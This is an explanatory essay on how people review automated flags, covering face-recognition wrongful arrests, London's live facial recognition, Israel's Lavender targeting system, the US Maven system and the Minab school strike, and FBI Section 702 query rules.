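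In Green's reading of the research, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. The specialist examiners' 20-point advantage shows that some people can do the job much better, though this may be partly due to talent. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the "fraudulent" photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service or amount of training. For face matching, then, an agency might gain more by testing applicants and hiring the best than by training everyone.

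In the emissions experiment, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they also rejected more correct ones. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of the workers made no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that the workers were already trying their best. We can infer little from this about personal accountability, because missing out on 75 pence is much less serious than having to answer for a wrongful arrest.

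Extra work changed behaviour more than money did. Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they called an answer wrong, which made them reject fewer answers. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy did not fall. The two effects could balance because right and wrong answers were about equally common. Where 99 per cent of flags are wrong, the same reluctance to reject would do far more harm than good. An agency that demands a written reason for each rejection but lets reviewers confirm with one click may be creating this reluctance. It could avoid this by asking for a reason in both cases.

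## How police check computer matches and alerts

Even experienced reviewers pick the wrong face, so under many police forces' rules a face match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip. Officers must find other evidence before making an arrest. How well this protects people depends on what officers accept as other evidence and whether they look for it.

### From a photograph to an arrest

A detective usually starts with a still from a security camera, called the "probe image". Software compares it with a database of known faces, often police mugshots, and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. An examiner or the detective looks through the list and may choose one person. The detective should then look for other evidence tying this person to the crime, such as phone records, fingerprints or a card payment. If she finds enough, she asks a judge for an arrest warrant. The examiner,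 the detective and the judge can each stop a mistake.

Police reviewers have many wrong matches to reject, because most people on a candidate list are innocent even when the software works perfectly. If the list has 25 names and one is the culprit's, the other 24, or 96 per cent, are wrong. If the culprit has never been in the database, every name is wrong. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), a court filing, former Detroit police chief James Craig happened to give the same 96 per cent figure when he said how often the technology by itself would misidentify people, though he gave it as approximate.

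Many systems give each candidate a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces look to the software. A 93 per cent match is easily misread as a 93 per cent chance of having the right person. Identical twins might score close to 100 per cent despite being different people. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a former casino guard in Reno, Nevada, who says he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 per cent. He thinks about half of all the casino's alerts were false, while its security director put the figure at about 10 per cent.

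### How often officers skip the other evidence

*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) is the broadest investigation of what American officers do with these leads. Reporters identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases where it had led to arrests. Seventeen gave too little detail to show what officers had checked. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence against them and, in most cases, in violation of the department's own rules. In one report, police called such a result a "100% match".

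The newspaper counted departments, and only those with usable records, so its figure doesn't mean that two thirds of arrests after a face match lacked other evidence. Not everyone arrested this way is innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor said that officers have to be able to use common sense.

In January 2025 the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests that followed face recognition matches. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, named 14 people in April 2026, and two months later the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15. These are minimum figures, since police rarely tell the public, or even the accused, that they used the software. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, was jailed for six months starting in 2021 over bank frauds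 in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She learned only years later that a face match had led police to her.

Calculating an error rate from the 15 arrests would require knowing how many searches police made. The number may be very large, since one supplier, Clearview AI, told potential investors that 3,100 departments used its tools. Police also credit the software with solving difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used it alongside phone locations and social media posts, which is how the rules intend officers to treat a lead. The inquiry produced more than 1,200 convictions.

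### The case against Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis, Missouri. According to the Post, Detective Matthew Shute watched the footage and canvassed homeless shelters but still had no suspect months later. He then used software to compare a still from the video with more than 250,000 local mugshots. The software's manual calls for a high-quality image, but a hood and a surgical mask hid much of the man's face.

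The software returned several possible matches, and Shute settled on Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. Gatlin's picture was in the database because police had arrested him for traffic violations and on a burglary charge that prosecutors later dropped. Shute later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent connection to the platform and no history of violence.

The city's policy called for other evidence. But nobody asked Gatlin where he had been until eight months after the attack. By then he thought he had been at home but could not be sure. Instead, detectives took six photographs to Feldman, who had a brain injury from the beating and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not accept this at once, and Feldman began to waver. One of them asked him to think about the attacker's complexion,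 hair and clothing, then to picture the two remaining men in a stocking cap. When Feldman picked Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

Police charged Gatlin on that evidence alone. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched an officer's body-camera recording of the lineup and threw out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

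The detectives skipped the search for independent evidence and contaminated the lineup they used instead. An officer who did not know which man was the suspect could have run the lineup more fairly, without steering Feldman, but it would still have had a problem that affects any lineup built around a face match.

If the culprit has a thin face, a short beard and a broad nose, software that searches 250,000 mugshots may well find an innocent man with all three. Police then put his photograph among those of five "fillers", people who are not suspects and may share only one or two of these features. A witness who remembers the culprit very well will probably choose the innocent man because he best matches her memory. According to Yu and Wessler, lineups tainted in this way led to at least seven of the known wrongful arrests.

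Police may sincerely regard a photo lineup held after a face recognition match as a second piece of evidence. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that software flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor in his arrest, but the only other step Reason could identify was a photo lineup shown to the witness and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work.

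A trained examiner does not solve the problem either, because she relies on the same resemblance as the software. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a Michigan state examiner picked him out of hundreds of candidates. She later testified that his lips, cheeks and facial hair closely matched those of a man stealing watches. A time card or a phone's location is a better check because it doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

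### When other evidence contradicts the match

Officers sometimes have evidence against a match and still make the arrest. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and software matched the grainy photo to Robert Dillon with a score of 93 per cent. Dillon lived about 300 miles away. According to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the investigator searched a database of number-plate readings and found no record of Dillon's cars in the area around that date.

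The negative plate search proves little by itself, since a man can travel without his car, but it was a reason to keep looking. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and the suspect had collected an order placed in advance, which probably left payment details. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police never asked McDonald's for those details and that the investigator left the negative plate search out of his warrant application. Prosecutors dropped the charge after Dillon's lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work.

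A police officer in Reno arrested Jason Killinger, a casino customer, after the casino's software matched him with a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger produced several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name, but the officer suspected that he had an accomplice in the state's licensing office. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish who he was. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

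Software can also correctly identify someone who did not commit the crime. In Miami, it correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's security footage, but he was there to cash a legitimate cheque, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a Jacksonville man, Nick, whom police accused of trying to entice a child online. Someone impersonating Nick had sent his pictures to an undercover officer. Even a perfect examiner would have confirmed both matches, just as an officer who correctly reads a swapped number plate will confirm the alert.

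### What reaches the judge

A judicial officer's review of charges is of little use if the officer does not know where the suspect's name came from. In the Maryland case, a bank investigator told Montgomery County police that face recognition had identified Williams, but the police did not mention this when they sought charges, according to The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’*. Police in two other counties received a message that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County. By then, one uncorroborated match looked like the result of a police investigation. Anne Arundel County police, who also charged Williams, say they corroborate outside tips and that an independent judicial officer reviews all charges.

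In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky addressed how police check computer matches in a case against a Florence detective. The detective had run a picture of a man with a suspicious cheque through face recognition and obtained a warrant for Alain Vizcay Osorio. He wrote in his sworn complaint that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. A grand jury also indicted Osorio, who later showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

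The judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He compared unquestioning trust in the software to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The ruling, which takes Osorio's allegations as true, only lets his lawsuit continue. The detective denies wrongdoing and may still win.

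Porcha Woodruff lost a similar case in August 2025. Detroit police had arrested her for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a lineup in which the victim picked her. Ed White, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, reports that the judge found the arrest troubling but ruled for the officer because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. The two rulings are compatible because a match alone may not justify an arrest, but a match plus a witness identification may, even if the software in effect chose whom the witness would pick.

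### Detroit's rule against the shortcut

In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must find independent evidence before they seek a warrant for someone the software picked out. A lineup that follows from a face search no longer counts as independent evidence. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law, according to Yu and Wessler. A rule like this would have barred Gatlin's arrest, because police had only the match and the lineup.

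Some evidence suggests that it works. Detroit police are known to have made three wrongful arrests after face matches, in 2019, 2020 and February 2023. The list Yu and Wessler published in April 2026 contains no later Detroit case. But cases can take years to surface, as Kimberlee Williams's did. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023. An AI system wrote that summary, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, Detroit may be making fewer wrongful arrests mainly because it makes far fewer searches. Searches also began falling before the settlement, and the fall does not show how many culprits the city now fails to find.

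### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police mount cameras on vans or lampposts and use face recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people they are looking for. When the software raises an alert, a nearby officer compares the person with the watchlist photograph and decides whether to make a stop. The officer has only seconds to decide, but can then ask for identification and may discover a mistake within minutes.

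Fussey and Murray observed six early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). The software produced 42 matches, and police staff judged 16 of them not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 they stopped showed that 14 had been matched wrongly and eight correctly.

Human review roughly doubled the precision in these trials, from 19 per cent (eight correct matches out of 42) to 36 per cent (eight out of 22). But if the 16 matches rejected by staff were all wrong, the staff still let through 14 of 30 wrong matches, nearly half.

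*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Tony Thompson, 2019) reported that the police attacked the findings. They preferred to count errors against all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both figures can be correct, since four in five is the share of flags that were wrong and one in 1,000 is the share of scanned faces that were wrongly flagged.

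The latest police figures are much better. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces last year and raised 12 false alerts, or about one for every 250,000 faces. None led to an arrest. The force has made over 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024, or roughly 900 a year. At that rate, about 99 per cent of alerts would be correct, unless there were many alerts where police never learned who the person was. The force compiles these figures itself, and they do not show how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

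Conditions are also much easier in London than in the American cases. The police can choose good watchlist photographs, the software compares each face with a limited list, and officers can question the person on the spot. An American detective with a blurred still may be searching hundreds of thousands of mugshots for someone who is not among them.

Showing identification does not always resolve a false match. In 2024, facial recognition software misidentified Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, and police detained him and threatened him with arrest. He says his bank cards and passport did not convince them that the software was wrong. The force has since paid him a settlement, according to *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*, a statement by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that joined him in challenging the technology in court.

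They lost that challenge in April 2026, and Thompson plans to appeal. The High Court held that the force's policy sufficiently limits where officers may use the cameras and whom they may look for, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against police in South Wales because their policy left officers too much discretion. The High Court case was about the policy, so the ruling is little evidence of how well officers check an alert.

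During a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, over 470,000 people passed live facial recognition cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that police will start using similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year.

### Reading the plate before the stop

A misread number plate should be easier to catch than a mistaken face match, because an officer can read the plate on the car and see whether the make and colour fit the alert. But one night in 2009, San Francisco police stopped Denise Green, a 47-year-old driver, without first reading her plate. A camera on a police car had misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of her burgundy Lexus and matched it to a stolen plate that belonged to a grey truck. The photograph was too blurred to read, and the officers in the camera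 car radioed the alert to colleagues without confirming the plate. A sergeant could have read it when he was behind Green's car at a red light, but he assumed the first officers had already done so. Police ordered her out at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an unconfirmed plate alert does not by itself justify a stop. It left a jury to decide whether the officers had acted reasonably, and the city later settled. The case shows how an alert can go unchecked when two people could review it but each relies on the other to do so.

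Officers can't verify an alert about a driver's route just by reading the plate. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol uses plate readers and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes look suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car, and the officers often give a different reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the windscreen. Matching the plate confirms that they have the right car, but they still don't know whether the driver was smuggling something or visiting family. They may have to search the car to find out, so the stop comes before any real check of the flag.

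### A false alarm that reviewers had cancelled

Reviewers can also correctly reject an alert and still fail to protect the person it flagged. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's safety staff reportedly looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed police arrived, made Allen kneel and handcuffed him.

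The supplier, Omnilert, said its system had worked as intended, because it had passed a possible threat to people for a quick check. The safety staff made that check and cancelled the alert. But the principal could still act on it, and the officers who came to the school were responding to her report.

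## Officers who approve targets in war

Israeli intelligence officers say that during the war in Gaza they approved people as targets after checks of about 20 seconds. Police can release a man they stopped by mistake, but nobody can undo an air strike, so one might expect an army to check a flag more carefully than a police force does.

Six officers gave their accounts in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. All six served in the war that began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023.

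### From phone records to an air strike

In Israel's earlier wars, the army bombed people in their own homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a commander, find out where he lived and establish when he was at home. The work was slow, but there were only a few dozen names. After 7 October, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be targeted at home, whatever his rank. This added tens of thousands of people, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war.

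The army used Lavender to find them. Lavender resembles the invented railway system, but it scores a whole population, and officers act on its flags by ordering airstrikes. Israel collects information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Lavender learned from the records of known militants which facts tend to go with membership of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gave almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100.

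A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists facts that could raise such a rating, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender uses the last two, the war probably raised many people's ratings, because it drove almost the whole population from their homes and, according to one source, people were changing phones all the time.

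Anyone Lavender rated above a threshold became a potential target, and officers could move the threshold. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said his superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days with too few, the army attacked people with lower ratings. The list of potential targets peaked at 37,000 names. When the threshold was low, Lavender also flagged police officers and civil defence workers, who in B.'s view did not really endanger soldiers.

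Once an officer had approved a flag, a second system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the person and sent an alert when he came home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night, when his family was there too. Three of the sources said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive ones. A separate system, the Gospel, or Habsora, flags buildings. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, cites an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

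Some of the most important human decisions were about how many people to track. One officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later considered this a serious decision. In a day, he had put far more people at risk than the one household a reviewer could spare by rejecting a flag.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

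About two weeks into the war, army intelligence staff tested Lavender by checking several hundred of its flags by hand, and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the flags without looking at the intelligence behind them.

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. This is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

A precision of 90 per cent is very high for a system that watches a whole population. In the hypothetical search of ten million people, it was 1 per cent. Yet if 3,700 of Lavender's flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged about one innocent resident in 600, a higher rate than in that example. Lavender's precision was higher only because militants are much more common in Gaza than the people sought in the example. If the other 33,300 flags were correct, at least one resident in 70 was a militant.

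The true number of wrong flags could be well above or below 3,700. If the staff checked 300 flags, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. A change in the threshold for flagging people could make a bigger difference. Suppose the staff tested Lavender when it flagged 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly, and the army then lowered the threshold, adding 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them. If Lavender was right about only 70 per cent of those added, another 5,100 flags would be wrong, bringing the total to 7,100.

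The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran a government as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team's examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they counted some civilians as correct flags.

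### What an officer could find out in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each flag, checking that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. No women serve in the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, so the army assumed a flag on a woman was a mistake. Officers made other checks at first but dropped them once they felt Lavender was usually right.

The sources described several kinds of wrong flag. Most would have needed a different check:

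| Whom Lavender flagged by mistake | What might have exposed the mistake | Would checking for a man be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman using a militant's old phone | Her voice | Yes |
| A militant's son or brother using his phone | An older recording of the militant, or a change in whom the phone calls | No |
| A man with the same name and nickname as a militant | His address or his relatives' names | No |
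| A policeman or civil defence worker | His employer | No |
| A militant's male relative | What the two men talked about | No |

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that the militant had given to his son, his older brother or some other man. The check for a man's voice could not catch those mistakes. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrong flags were on women, the check would have removed 740 of them and left 2,960 wrongly flagged men, raising precision from 90 to about 92 per cent. If the staff drew their sample after this check, the 90 per cent already includes its benefit.

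Reviewing 37,000 flags takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer reviews in just over two weeks. The army's older method was much slower. If it took one analyst a full day per person, the same hundred analysts would need 370 days.

B. said he handled dozens of flags a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty flags would have taken only 20 minutes of his shift. He may well have had other work, but this suggests that the army kept the check short because it trusted Lavender, and not only because its officers had no time.

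Some of the officers defended the short checks. One said it was worth spending an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that in war one had to accept the software's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

B. has a point, because a grieving reviewer could easily judge worse than the software. But grief and anger could also affect the people who chose the threshold and decided how many civilians a strike could kill. B. himself described the mood after 7 October as vindictive.

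Confirming that a man was a militant also didn't settle whether to bomb his house. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against the Islamic State group, said in 2021 that he had to ask the head of US Central Command for special permission to carry out a strike that he expected to kill 15 civilians. Having to ask was a form of review, and it slowed him down. An Israeli officer identified as A. said nobody needed special permission to kill 20 civilians along with a junior militant.

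### The army's account

The Israeli army (IDF) rejects much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm case by case. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

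*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile the two accounts. It notes that the army does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The remaining disagreement could partly reflect a difference between rules and practice, since the statement to the Guardian mostly describes what the directives require, while the officers describe what they did. If the second person to approve a target relies on the first, the target can receive both approvals after only a 20-second check.

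The officers and the IDF may also be talking about different periods. The officers mostly described the first weeks of the war, and said that by 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure. Analysts may have been examining each target properly by the time the IDF replied.

But the IDF also says that it uses no AI system to identify militants or try to predict who is one. This contradicts the officers, and other evidence supports their account. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021, and insisted that people made the decisions. So the army had such software before the war, though the lecture does not show how officers used it afterwards.

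The officers' figures are harder to confirm. The Guardian published the same accounts, but it got them from +972 (Fortune, 2024), so its article does not add a second set of witnesses. The officers also differ on some details. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with a general approval about two weeks into the war.

Yuval Abraham, who reports for +972, told a journalism festival that his sources fall into two groups with nearly opposite views of what they did, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Several saw nothing wrong with the method, which makes it less likely that the sources invented the story to embarrass the army. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many of Lavender's flags its analysts rejected in the first weeks of the war, a figure its statement does not include.

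### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, has broader uses than Lavender. It combines data from more than 150 sources, and officers use it to choose targets, plan attacks and direct forces.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that in tests of recognising objects in images, one of Maven's tasks, the software was right about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures support having a human check, because the reviewer, unlike the volunteers in the face-matching experiment, is better at the task than the software. But the figures are more than two years old, and Maven may have improved since.

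The claim that about 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 comes from a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study compared how much work a targeting team in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps got through with how much the team in the 2003 invasion of Iraq did. It does not show whether the smaller team would notice as many mistakes.

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had prepared the target list beforehand, so nobody had to check each one at the strike rate of about one every 86 seconds. Over an eight-hour day, 20 people sharing 1,000 targets could spend about ten minutes on each, while 2,000 people could put 16 hours of work into each. The real staffing may have been quite different.

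Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally then review the targets. If the list arrives sooner and is longer, the same number of reviewers will have less time for each target.

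### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an article on the Slovenian site 24ur.

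The latest official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the US knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

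The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon began its own investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to delay the report's release until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Both houses of Congress are considering provisions that would force the report's release.

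Until then, the inside account comes from unnamed officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. They said an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded the change in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day.

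Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory information. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, which looks like an error of omission. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function to Maven that looks for such problems and has already caught some.

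The school's site had been in a military database for years before anyone loaded it into Maven, so it would be wrong to say that AI discovered the school and proposed bombing it. It is not known how the site got from the pool of potential targets to the first day's list. Maven may have ranked it highly, or an officer may have chosen it because Revolutionary Guard naval sites were a priority.

The officials blamed both old data and a hurried review, and both probably mattered. The school would presumably not have been on the list if its database entry had been correct. The entry had been out of date since at least 2017, but a reviewer could still have caught the mistake before the attack.

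More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at new evidence. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that the reviewers relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the school's painted walls and football pitch were already visible in 2018, so the imagery may have been older than reported or less detailed. Either way, an analyst could have studied it for an hour and still approved the target, when a recent image might have quickly changed her mind.

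The Pentagon had teams whose job included this kind of check. They mapped the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and looked for less dangerous ways to attack it. The Biden administration had built them up after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut their staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided to leave the group out of the planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have saved the school.

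### Whether the checks had to be so quick

American commanders say that people made every final decision. In its account, Bloomberg neither contradicts this nor claims that Maven ordered the strike. But an officer can make the final decision to bomb a school while believing it is a naval base.

Commanders also argue that speed protects troops. Before the war, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The argument is serious because a missile launcher that survives the first hour can still be used to kill American soldiers.

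Urgency justifies striking quickly, but the military can check many of its targets long before it strikes them. Analysts have to check a mobile launcher quickly because it may drive away while they are still studying it, but they can check a building well in advance. They could have compared the Minab entry with a recent photograph in any month since 2018, at no risk to troops. If the US had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, as the UN mission reported, it had reason to act before he left, but analysts could already have checked what the building was.

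An officer can check days before a strike whether a man flagged by Lavender belongs to Hamas, because that seldom changes overnight. But whether he is at home can change within minutes, so an officer needs to check that just before the bomb falls. According to +972, officers sometimes skipped this check too, and the army bombed the house when the man was not there.

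## Analysts who search intercepted communications

An officer who approves a target starts from what a system shows him, but an intelligence analyst can also search a store of intercepted messages for a name she has chosen herself. Her judgment is meant to protect the people whose messages are in the store, but she can also read those messages.

The best-documented store of intercepted communications is the one US agencies fill under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Four agencies can search the data: the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the FBI, which investigates ordinary crimes as well as spies and terrorists.

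### How an American's emails get into the store

Section 702 lets the government order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it believes to be abroad. The agencies can target a foreigner who is not a suspect, as long as they expect his messages to contain intelligence about terrorism, weapons proliferation, a foreign government or, since 2025, the international drug trade. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually meets in secret, approves the categories and the agencies' rules once a year, but no judge approves each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

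The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans, including permanent residents and American companies, but it can collect messages they exchange with foreigners it targets. Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Istanbul because it thinks he sells missile parts. If his cousin in Ohio emails him about a wedding, the email provider hands over her message with the rest of his correspondence. Her emails to friends in Ohio are not collected. For this reason, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) says that the programme is not bulk collection. Staff wrote the report, and the board, a government watchdog, had too few members to vote on it.

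A query is a search of the store, for instance for the cousin's name or email address. The board's staff describe it as a way for an analyst to focus on part of what the agencies already hold. An analyst reading about missile parts might come across the cousin's email by chance, but an analyst who searches for her sees all the stored messages between the two cousins. When the British government defended its own interception in the European Court of Human Rights, it said the meaningful intrusion happens at about this point.

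Three US federal appeals courts have held that agencies need no warrant to collect an American's messages incidentally. But a court in New York ruled that searching the stored data is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, as Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025) reports.

### What an FBI analyst must do before she searches

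The FBI can search only messages from targets relevant to its own open national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600 people and organisations.

If an FBI analyst wants to search for the cousin, she must first choose to include Section 702 data, because the system leaves it out by default. She labels the search term as American and writes down her reason. The search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, she needs specific facts that lead her to expect it will, and she must design it to avoid pulling in other material unnecessarily. A bank record showing that the cousin received money from the engineer's company might be enough, though the family relationship alone probably would not be.

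An FBI lawyer must then approve the search, unless someone's life is in danger. If the search concerns a politician, a candidate or a journalist, the FBI's deputy director must approve it too. The system records the approval. An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each later check the record, which contains the search term, the written reason, the date and the analyst's name.

Three people review the analyst's decision, and all of them work for the department that wants the information. None is a judge, and the analyst does not have to show probable cause to believe that the cousin has done anything wrong. Privacy campaigners and some members of both parties want Congress to require a warrant. Many intelligence officials reply that warrants would slow urgent investigations.

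### Protesters, donors and a former girlfriend

Most of these safeguards followed years of misuse. Justice Department auditors noticed a rise in improper FBI queries from about 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, but improper searches continued. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) lists examples that auditors reported in 2020 and 2021. FBI staff searched for people arrested in connection with the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol attack, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

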